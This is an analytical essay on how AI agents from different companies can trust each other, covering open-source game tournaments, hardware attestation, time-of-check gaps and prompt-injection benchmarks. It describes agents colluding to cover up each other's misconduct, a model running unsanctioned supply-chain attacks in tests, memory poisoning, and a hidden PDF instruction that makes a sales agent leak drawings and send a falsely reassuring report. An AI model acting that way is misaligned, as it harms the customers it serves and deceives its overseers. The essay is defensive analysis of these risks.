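Luck played a large part in this, since each pair of programs met only once. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the three random programs came third, sixth and seventh on average. The new winner cooperated only with programs that always cooperated. Against the rest, it waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a program trying to simulate it might run out of time. Many entrants were new to the programming language, and some had prepared for sophisticated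 opponents when most were simple. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how hard such programs were to write in 2013 than of what a well-written one could achieve.

Language models let players write strategies without programming. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass measures utility as ln(1 + *v*), where *v* is the amount received, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. By taking all the units instead of splitting them, the dictator gains 0.68 in utility and the other player loses 3.43.

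Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. The two lowest scores were 48.08 for unconditional sharing and 40.43 for unconditional taking. Two other models judged the same 81 decisions and agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of them. Everyone always taking is still an equilibrium, because no single player gains by switching.

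The compatibility problem also arose between two broadly cooperative strategies, which took from each other. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who shares with selfish players, including unconditionally generous players. "Chivalry" treats other players as they would treat an unconditionally generous one.

When Mirror plays against a copy of itself, its rule allows either both copies to share or both to take. The judging model chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge and not to the strategy, so a different judge might have chosen differently. The judge also carries out every document faithfully, so no player can write "share" and then take. In a real exchange, no such judge guarantees that an agent will follow its published strategy.

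Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategic code. They gave models the source code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but the programs were far simpler than a sales agent built on a language model.

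In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play a game. The programs played ten rounds, and each copy could then read the other's program before writing a new one. This happened ten times in each run. Some copies had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's previous move. The first programs in each run relied most on reading the opponent's code, and later programs relied on it much less.

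This makes the experiment weak evidence about strangers who meet once, because the programs could cooperate solely in response to their shared history. The results also varied with the game. The researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over the population. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the purely self-interested type always won. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the idea.

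### Partial transparency and collusion

Companies will often have only partial knowledge of each other's agents. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with a library of eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD. Each program receives a clue about which of the eight it is facing. The transparency level ranges from 0, where the clue gives no information, to 1, where it identifies the other program exactly. Each program also has a caution setting. At 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. The payoffs differ slightly from those above: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and, when only one side defects, 3 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator.

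Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation when the clues concerned the programs' behaviour, and 0.07 was enough when they concerned the text of the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

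These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about pairings whose outcome is unknown. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The experiment supports the idea that incomplete knowledge can be enough for cooperation, but the manufacturer can't use it to determine how much of the supplier's code it needs to see.

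Duclaux and colleagues present this result mainly as a warning. Some safety methods rely on AI agents to check one another. If two such agents both do better when neither reports the other's misconduct than when both do, but each is tempted to report, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means covering up. Letting them read each other's code makes the cover-up easier to sustain.

The manufacturer has a similar reason to worry. Suppose two of the forty suppliers have sales agents that can read each other's code, and each agent quotes a high price only if the other's program will too. Neither supplier can then undercut the other by surprise, because the other's agent would see the change and lower its price too. The manufacturer would pay more for its housings without the suppliers needing to talk to each other.

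One reply is that auditors can also read code that is open to other agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that regulators and security teams can inspect and test such programs, and in some cases formally verify them, although they did not do so themselves. Such checks would catch a program with an explicit rule about a rival's prices. They are less effective against a general-purpose program such as FairBot, whose code is the same whether it is protecting drawings or keeping prices high. An auditor would have to look at what "cooperate" means in each use.

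A second reply is to control who can read what, as Duclaux and colleagues suggest for agents that check one another. The supplier's agent could show its code to customers and hide it from competitors. But a competitor might pose as a customer, so the agent would need to identify the company it was dealing with as well as the program.

Transparency can also help one side exploit the other, so the supplier would want to keep its pricing instructions secret. FairBot's code is completely readable, yet it never cooperates with a defector. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, agents instructed to deceive didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Neither result covers price negotiations, where just knowing the other side's limit is an advantage. There, the supplier would be safer disclosing only part of its agent or relying on a confidential audit.

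### How reliable the attestation must be

All these designs assume that the program an agent shows is the one it runs, and that the other side can analyse it. Attestation can confirm the first assumption, at least at the moment of the check. The second also requires readable source code, a copy to run or a trusted audit.

Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where the first assumption fails completely, so that each player can always make its program take any action without changing what the other side sees. They prove that the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices of program) are then those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. The manufacturer is in this position if, for example, the supplier's system prompt lies outside the measurement, because the manufacturer's agent then has nothing to respond to, however clever its program is.

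In practice, the assumption probably holds only some of the time. Let *p* be the probability that the supplier's agent, when it acts, is still the cooperative program that the manufacturer saw, and assume that it defects otherwise. If the manufacturer submits a conditional cooperator, its program reads a cooperative program and cooperates. The manufacturer then gets 2 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, or 2*p* on average. If it submits an open defector instead, the supplier's program reads this and defects, and the manufacturer gets 1 either way. The manufacturer therefore does better by cooperating only if 2*p* > 1, which means *p* must be above one half.

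The figure of one half comes from the payoffs in the table. More generally, let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection and *S* the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Cooperation pays if *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *P*, or

*p* > (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*)

For the pump order, *R* is the £10,000 saving, *P* is zero because the manufacturer can walk away, and *S* is its loss from bad conduct. The formula gives the same thresholds as at the start, 80% for the deposit alone and 95% with the drawings, but they now apply to a narrower question.

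The manufacturer can also misread the code, which lowers *p*. Suppose the manufacturer is right 90% of the time when it judges a program to be cooperative, and there is a 90% chance that the program is still unchanged when it acts. If these are independent, *p* is 81%, which is barely enough for the deposit and well below what the drawings require.

The supplier has some control over *p*, so it is not a fixed failure rate like that of a hard disk. Once the manufacturer's agent has committed to cooperating, a supplier that swaps in a defector gets 3 instead of 2. A purely self-interested supplier will therefore make the swap whenever it costs less than 1, so *p* depends heavily on how difficult and expensive it is to change the agent between the check and when it acts.

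## What can change after the check

Suppose the purchasing agent checks the sales agent on Monday morning, finds that every measurement matches the audited build, and sends the drawings that afternoon. The supplier keeps the drawings while the two companies settle the details, and has to return the deposit five weeks later if the order falls through. The fourth premise is that the agent handling the drawings and the deposit during those weeks is still the one that passed the check on Monday.

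Programmers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*, or TOCTOU. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. Attestation has a similar weakness. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) points out that a report covers only the moment of measurement, not the time before it or between two reports. In one of the paper's examples, someone makes an electricity sensor send false readings and reinstalls the approved software just before each scheduled check.

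Sending the drawings takes seconds, but their time of use has no natural end, because the supplier's agent could misuse them for as long as it holds them.

### Five kinds of change

The most worrying change is a deliberate swap. The supplier can pass the check with the audited build, then substitute a different agent before the purchasing agent reconnects with a revised drawing.

Even an ordinary update made without bad intent can matter. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) considers an operator that replaces only the model and keeps the agent's persona, memory and standing rules. Operators expect the agent to stay the same, which the paper calls an untested assumption. The paper defines drift as a change in the agent's compliance decisions that is larger than their variation between repeated runs. An auditor could use the same test to decide whether an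 updated sales agent needs a full new audit.

The supplier may also edit the prompt or add a tool, and a tool on somebody else's server can change without the supplier doing anything. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and traces several apparently separate problems to authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever". In one of them, a program examines a tool's description when it first finds the tool and then relies on that description for every later call.

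An agent's memory changes constantly. After two hundred conversations, the sales agent's notes might include another customer's false claim that the pump maker has agreed to share its drawings.

Finally, the sales agent may hand part of the job to another agent. If it sends a drawing to a machining company's agent for a cost estimate, two agents now hold the drawing, but the manufacturer's check on Monday covered only the sales agent.

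### A simple model of the gap

An honest supplier changes its agent for its own reasons, at times the manufacturer can't predict. In an example with invented figures, the supplier updates the program once every 90 days on average, edits the prompt every 60 days, and changes the model or a tool every 180 days. If these changes arrive at random and independently, their rates add up:

1/90 + 1/60 + 1/180 = 1/30

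Some change therefore arrives once in 30 days on average, and the probability that nothing has changed *t* days after the check is

P(no change) = exp(−*t*/30)

This probability is 97% after one day and 79% after a week. After about 21 days it falls below one half, the threshold for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma above. On day 35, when the deposit falls due, it is 31%. Even if the manufacturer were certain of everything else, its confidence would stay above the 80% threshold for the deposit for only 6.7 days after a single check, and above the 95% threshold with the drawings at stake for about a day and a half.

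The model overstates the risk because most changes are harmless. If only one change in ten affects how the agent treats customers' property, the probability that no harmful change has occurred is exp(−*t*/300), which stays above one half for about 208 days. The model can also understate the chance of a change. If a supplier updates its agent every Friday, the agent is certain to be running a new build within a week of the check, although the model gives a 79% chance of no change.

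Its most serious omission is an operator that swaps on purpose just after the check. Let *s* be the probability that the supplier is of this kind. Then

*p* = (1 − *s*) × exp(−*t*/30)

Shortening the gap brings the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change the first. If *s* is 10% (again an invented figure), *p* can't exceed 90% however soon after the check the agent acts. That is enough for the deposit but not for the drawings. To do better, the manufacturer needs a way to make the swap difficult or visible.

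### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* provides some evidence on whether comparing an agent with its approved version catches changes. Its simulation contains eight organisations, each with five agents doing university administration, but the security tests used only two of the organisations. The researchers wrote 14 attack cases and ran 75 trials of each, three for every combination of five wordings and five agent models. Five language models then judged each trial by majority vote.

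The researchers added the defences one at a time, beginning with signatures and certificates. They next added a check that compared the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. The table gives the share of attacks stopped before and after they added this check.

| Attack | Without configuration checks | With configuration checks |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
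| Tampered tool | 81% | 100% |
| Tampered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

Without the checks, the only protection was the model's refusal to do something that looked harmful. Nothing stopped the model replacement, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job. The checks did not affect prompt injection, because it leaves the model, tools and prompt unchanged. Rates of resistance to it ranged from 0% for two models to 93% for another.

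Adding rules on individual database calls, the last step, raised the share of repeated transactions stopped from 15% to 75%, and the share of unauthorised changes to another organisation's records stopped from 16% to 71%. All the defences together raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, or from 40% to 80% for the 11 cases that the researchers ran at every stage. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

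The 100% figures are weaker evidence for the fourth premise than they look. The program compares a stored value with a current one in the same process, so it could hardly miss a difference. It makes this comparison only once, when a request enters the network, so the experiment did not test a change made after the check.

The simulation also differs from the case of two strangers, because the organisation whose agent is about to answer checks that agent against its own approved version. The researchers have released a software package that lets the receiving organisation check the calling agent instead, but their results come from the simulation. With the package, the caller's own host still produces the reports, so a dishonest supplier could falsify them.

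The other limits mostly affect the smaller differences. The agent models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old, and newer ones might refuse more of the attacks unaided. Four of the five judges were also tested models, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes. In cases that no defence targeted, results moved by 10 to 25 points for no clear reason. For three cases, including the tampered prompt, the researchers measured only the start and the decisive step and inferred the other stages. The 27% in the table for the tampered prompt is therefore the result with no defences, carried forward.

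### Checking again

If a fresh comparison reliably finds a changed configuration, the manufacturer could repeat the comparison or find another way to keep Monday's result valid. The table assumes sound hardware and shows whether each remedy would reveal or block each kind of change.

| Remedy | Swap | Update | New prompt or tool | Memory | Unchecked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-attestation | If still in place | Yes | If measured on loading | No | No |
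| Evidence with every response | For that response | Yes | If measured on loading | No | No |
| Key confined to the TEE | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Short-lived credentials | If the issuer checks again | If the issuer checks again | If the issuer checks again | No | If it needs its own |
| Revocation | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it |

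*Re-attestation* means repeating the attestation later, on a timer or before each important action. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) notes that the RATS architecture leaves it to policy how fresh the evidence must be. *ESAU* (2026) says the right interval depends on the threat, the security required and the computing power available, and gives 2 seconds as the default interval for Keylime, a TPM-based attestation system. That is too short to hash a large model each time. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, saves time by reusing stored measurements of components.

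Even a new report can contain out-of-date measurements. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that, with AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, the report covers what the processor loaded at launch, plus any data the software inside adds. If the sales agent launched on Monday and loaded a new prompt on Wednesday, Thursday's report might not show the new prompt.

To make the new prompt visible, the measured program has to record each file it loads. TPMs and some TEEs have registers for this purpose. If *r* is the register's current value and *m* the measurement of the new file, the register changes to

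*r*ₙₑᵥ = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Nobody can reset the register without a restart, so Thursday's report would show that something had loaded after the audited files. The auditor would need to confirm that the program records each prompt and tool before the program uses it.

Checking at fixed times is a weak defence against a deliberate swap, because the supplier can restore the audited build before each check. Random timing is better. If the supplier runs another build for one hour a day and the manufacturer checks once a day at a random moment, each check has a 1 in 24 chance of catching it, and thirty checks have a 72% chance of catching it at least once. But De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues warn that malicious software may erase itself when it detects an incoming request. Random checks therefore work only if the supplier must answer faster than it can switch back.

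Their own system, RATA, closes this loophole, but only for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, where the entire program sits in one fixed place. Hardware records when the program memory last changed, and the attestation includes that record. A verifier checking on Friday could then learn that the program had not changed since Monday. The researchers formally verified the design, and it adds no running time. But it can only detect a change afterwards. Even if the sales agent had such a record, the manufacturer would receive it only after a swapped agent had copied the drawings.

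Checks of an agent's actions have a similar delay. In *Attestation is All You Need*, each test attack began midway between checks, so AEGIS detected it after about half the checking interval. That was 50 milliseconds with checks every tenth of a second and 5 seconds with checks every 10 seconds. With one check a second, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the system before detection, but only because the test attacks sent so little. At 100 megabits per second, an attack could send about 6 megabytes in half a second, which could be a complete drawing. AEGIS also relies on the computers' operator being honest, so it would help the supplier against a hijacked agent more than it would help the manufacturer against the supplier.

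### Checking just before acting

The manufacturer could repeat the attestation immediately before it releases a drawing or pays the deposit. In the decay model, a one-minute gap between attestation and action lowers the chance of an accidental change to about 1 in 43,000. Two studies measured how far such a gap can be shortened in language-model agents. They examined changes to the files and web pages an agent reads, not to its own code, but the timing problem is the same.

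*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) collects 66 office and banking tasks in which an agent makes at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something and a later one assumes that it hasn't changed. The paper tests three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's actual plans. The third defence merged the two calls into one operation, so the model no longer ran between them. With all three in place, the average gap between the calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If that share covers all 66 tasks, the number fell from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance.

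Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. In one case, the agent has instructions to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, then changes to $700 while the agent is deciding. All ten agents failed every case of this type. Three withstood layout changes, such as a pop-up covering a button, because they selected buttons by their identity in the page's code rather than their position on the screen.

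The researchers then gave one agent a check that runs just before each action and cancels that action if the page has changed. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% over ten runs of each of 14 cases. A warning in the system prompt made no measurable difference. The check took less than 0.05 seconds, but left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action. Planning took about 10 seconds.

A gap of 0.13 seconds is hard to exploit if the attacker doesn't know when it will occur, but the supplier knows exactly when its agent has answered the purchasing agent's nonce. Jiang and colleagues suggest eliminating the gap by having the browser accept an action with a condition and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. The pump maker could do something similar by making the drawings readable only by the audited build.

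Other designs repeat the check before every consequential step. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) addresses changes between the approval of an agent's action and its execution by comparing the approved conditions with the live ones before the action is carried out. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) requires an agent to make a fresh read-only check before each action that changes something, and each completed change cancels the previous check. For the manufacturer, this would mean a new attestation for every drawing and payment.

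*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that sends a new attestation with every response. This links the evidence to the use more tightly than a timer can. If the supplier swaps builds between two messages, the second message has no valid evidence. But a sales agent can misuse a drawing without sending the manufacturer a message. The private agent also lies outside the measurement, so a new prompt there would not show up in the evidence.

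### Keys that stay inside the measured environment

An ordinary company signing key still works after any change of agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) ranks agents' keys by how well they are protected. The lowest rank is for keys held in software, which the supplier could copy to another program. A higher rank is for keys held in a dedicated chip. Nobody can copy these keys, but the chip does not isolate the agent, so another program on the same machine might still get the chip to sign. The top rank is for keys held in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, where the software that runs the agent is measured.

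The channel key in the mutual attestation can have this top level of protection. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a design in which the TEE creates a new key pair each time it starts and puts the public key in its report. If the supplier shuts down the audited agent and starts another, the old private key disappears and the connection breaks. The purchasing agent must then require a new attestation for the new channel key. If it accepts the supplier's company certificate on Tuesday because Monday's attestation was fine, the supplier can replace the audited agent with a different one.

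If the drawings have to survive a restart, the agent must store them on disk encrypted with a *sealed* key, which the processor will recreate only for a TEE with the same measurement. This closes the time-of-check gap for the stored drawings, because a swapped build can copy the encrypted file but can't read it. Sealing doesn't protect the deposit, which is in the supplier's bank account.

Sealing data to one exact version of a program also prevents legitimate updates from reading it. Intel's SGX therefore lets a developer seal data to its own signing key, so that later versions from the same developer can read it. But if the supplier is the developer, it could sign a malicious version and use it to read the drawings. It would be safer for the audited program to pass the sealed key only to a later version on the auditor's approved list, though each update would then have to wait for the auditor's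 approval.

A valid signature from a confined key shows that the same environment is still signing, but not what has entered that environment since the check. The hardware measures the program when the program loads and does not measure it again before each signature. Suppose the program reads its system prompt from an unmeasured file every morning, and the prompt says "delete drawings after quoting" on Monday but "keep" on Tuesday. The program's measurement is the same on both days, so the same key signs Tuesday's messages. The program could also still sign with that key after the agent had added a false note to its memory or read a message with hidden instructions. An attacker who took control of the program through a bug could use the key too, without seeing it.

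A program can reduce this problem by discarding its key whenever it loads a new prompt or tool, which forces a new attestation. It can't do this for memory, because its saved notes change with every conversation.

The supplier can't read or edit the sales agent's sealed notes, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a machine's owner may be able to replace them with an older valid version. If the manufacturer tells the agent on Wednesday to delete the drawings, the supplier could restore Tuesday's notes on Thursday, and the agent would have no record of the instruction. A counter like the one in Omega can reveal the replacement.

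### Expiry and revocation

A short-lived credential limits how long an agent can rely on an old check. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses credentials that last about five minutes, after which the agent must get a new one. If the issuer demands new hardware evidence before each renewal, a build swapped in after the check will lose access within about five minutes. If the issuer only confirms that the account is in good standing, the swapped build can renew as easily as the original.

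*Revocation* withdraws a credential before it expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger it, including a changed prompt or model, a removed tool, poisoned memory and a leaked credential. The supplier would be the first to know about most of these. An honest supplier would report them, but one that had changed its prompt to keep the drawings would not.

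Revocation works better once the problem is known. In one of ATI's attack cases, a partner organisation had been compromised, and refusing all contact with it raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%. In four of the five remaining trials, no judge returned a verdict.

News of a revocation also takes time to spread. *VERA* (2026) estimates the number of operations that an agent can still carry out on withdrawn authority as

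*v* × (TTL + δ)

where *v* is the agent's rate of operations, TTL is the lifetime of its credential and δ is the delay before the news arrives. With invented figures of two tool calls a minute, a five-minute credential and a one-minute delay, the sales agent could make 12 more calls, and one is enough to send a drawing to a competitor.

Services can instead check a credential's status every time it is used, which *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) allows, but this adds a network request to each transaction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting the number of uses, because agents can do a great deal in a short time. A credential that allows one download of one drawing limits the damage even if the service is slow to learn that the credential should no longer be trusted. None of these measures can recover a drawing that has already been downloaded.

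### Tasks passed to other agents

If the sales agent sends the drawing to the machining company's agent, which forwards it to a materials specialist's agent, the manufacturer's attestation covers only the sales agent. ATI has the same gap. When a request passes between organisations, its simulation checks only whether the receiving organisation has been revoked. Rashidi cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it.

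Even when somebody has checked every agent, the chance that something goes wrong grows with each agent added to the chain. If each agent has an independent 95% chance of handling the drawings properly, there is only a 77% chance that all five agents in a chain will. To reach 95% for the whole chain, the manufacturer would need about 99% for each agent.

Withdrawing authority from such a chain is also difficult. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls the problem "largely unsolved" when agents can pass on credentials without contacting the original issuer. It isn't always obvious who should lose access, either. Suppose the sales agent authorises a machining agent and a haulage agent, and both of them authorise the same packaging agent. If the sales agent withdraws the machining agent's authority, the packaging agent still has valid authority through the haulage agent. *VERA* treats the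 delegations as a graph G. If R is the set of withdrawn links, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ R)

These are the agents that the original authority could reach before the withdrawal but can't reach afterwards. To apply this rule, somebody needs a complete record of who authorised whom, and the supplier may not want to show the manufacturer its list of subcontractors.

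*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* checks each request to a subordinate agent and rejects it if the provider or model differs from the approved one. It compares nothing else, so an altered prompt would pass. A stronger rule would have the sales agent send drawings only to agents that present hardware evidence of an audited build, and require those agents to apply the same rule. If this rule is part of the sales agent's measured program, the manufacturer can rely on it without contacting the other agents. But every subcontractor would then need an audited agent and suitable hardware, and a small machining company that receives its drawings by email has neither.

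## Why unchanged code can behave differently

Suppose the supplier's measurements cover every component of the sales agent, the hardware is sound, and nobody alters a file for five weeks. The manufacturer still has to rely on the fifth premise, that the agent will act as expected when it receives messages it has not seen before.

Let *C* be everything in the code identity, from the program to the policy. Let *xₜ* be what the agent reads at step *t*, *mₜ* its memory and *rₜ* the random numbers it draws. Its action *aₜ* and its next memory are then

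*aₜ* = F(*C*, *xₜ*, *mₜ*, *rₜ*)

*mₜ₊₁* = G(*C*, *xₜ*, *mₜ*, *rₜ*)

Attestation fixes *C* and leaves the other three open.

| What the action depends on | Example in the sales agent | Does attestation fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Program, weights, adapter | The model that drafts replies | Yes, if measured |
| System prompt, tool list, policy | "Delete drawings after quoting" | Yes, if measured |
| Messages and documents | A certificate from a steel stockist | No |
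| Replies from tools | Today's price of steel | No |
| Memory | Notes on earlier customers | No |
| Chance | Random numbers that pick the next word | No |

Under the second equation, a message from the first week can affect an action in the fifth. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack called MINJA that uses only ordinary queries to plant false notes in an agent's memory, and succeeds in planting them 98.2% of the time. A counter like Omega's wouldn't flag such a note, because the agent wrote it itself.

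A build's failure rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs, memories and random draws it gets. The same build could fail one time in a million with friendly customers and one time in five with determined attackers.

### Variation between runs

A language model gives every possible next word a score and then draws one at random, favouring high scores. If word *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

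P(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the sales agent is choosing between asking a human colleague (score 5) and emailing a drawing to a stranger (score 1). It emails the drawing 0.03% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 1.8% at 1 and 12% at 2. The temperature therefore belongs in the configuration, because a code identity that leaves it out could stay the same despite a very large change in risk.

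Identical requests can get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the word with the highest score. Processors round as they add, so the result of a long sum can vary slightly with the order of the additions, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. An operator can prevent this, but the model will run somewhat slower. An auditor could then replay a disputed conversation exactly, but the agent would be hardly any easier to predict, because a customer who phrases the same request differently gives it a new input.

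The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The following month, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described pre-release tests of a new OpenAI model. The model had to complete a cybersecurity evaluation while AISI watched whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

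If runs are independent, someone who watched three runs of Astra would have a 35% chance of seeing no completed attack. Chance is only part of the explanation, because other language models simulated the environment, so Astra's inputs probably differed between runs too. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block this sort of activity, so the 29.2% rate applies to the model without one of its usual components.

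### A document with hidden instructions

On Tuesday, the day after the manufacturer's check, the sales agent asks a steel stockist for a material certificate. An intruder who has taken over the stockist's mailbox replies with a PDF. In white text on a white background, the intruder has written that drawings for this alloy need an export check, given an address to send them to, and added that the customer need not be told. The agent reads the page as plain text, treats the instruction as part of its job and emails the pump maker's drawings to that address. It then tells the purchasing agent that the certificate has arrived and the price is unchanged.

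Every check still passes. The hashes of the program, weights and prompt are the same as on Monday. The channel key has never left the TEE, so the signature on the reassuring message is genuine. The sealed storage released the drawings to the build it was meant to serve. If the purchasing agent asks for new evidence on Wednesday, that evidence will pass too. *AI Identity* describes the general case, in which a TEE confirms that the running code is the code someone loaded, and a hijacked agent's credentials stay valid throughout. In the Agent Trust Infrastructure simulation, too, configuration checks made no difference to prompt injection.

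The supplier in this story is honest, so evidence about its character would not have helped. A dishonest supplier could exploit the same weakness. It can't edit the measured system prompt without failing attestation, but it can email its own agent a document containing malicious instructions. A successful injection would have much the same effect as a new prompt without changing any hash, and it would cost far less than attacking the processor. The supplier could then claim to be the victim.

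Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an assessment of 100 agents in commercial or public use. Of these, 98% had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world, which together make this kind of theft possible. A sales agent could hardly do its job without all three. The assessors also found that 83% of the defences claimed for these agents had no independent verification.

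### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it, as with the stockist's PDF. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

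Participants had advantages over a real attacker, because they could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But participants couldn't follow up after seeing the agent's reply, which a real attacker often could.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The harms included leaks of private data and unintended payments. Newer models do better on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on it in July, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the results.

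| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. These figures come from the developer of the top model in the table, but they suggest that the choice of weights matters a great deal, and that this alone makes a code identity that includes them worth having.

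The rest of the configuration can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A later VentureBeat article says that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, in Anthropic's own software. A supplier that rents the same model but runs it in its own program can't assume it will get the same result.

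For other agents the risk is still high. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, covers many models, some of them old and small. On average, a language model judged the agent compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs, while a fixed set of rules put the figure at 15.4%. The attacks also disrupted ordinary work. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of tasks that the judging model counted as completed fell from 77.5% to 62.6%.

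For some models, the manufacturer may not find any injection test results. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026 lists tests covering four kinds of use from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none from Google.

### What a clean test record is worth

The supplier could try to settle this with its own tests. Suppose an auditor runs the exact build on 1,000 realistic orders, some with hostile documents, and it handles the drawings properly every time. The code identity links these results to the agent now asking for the drawings.

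If the agent fails with probability *q* each time, independently, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

If the failure rate were above 0.3%, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. For *n* clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

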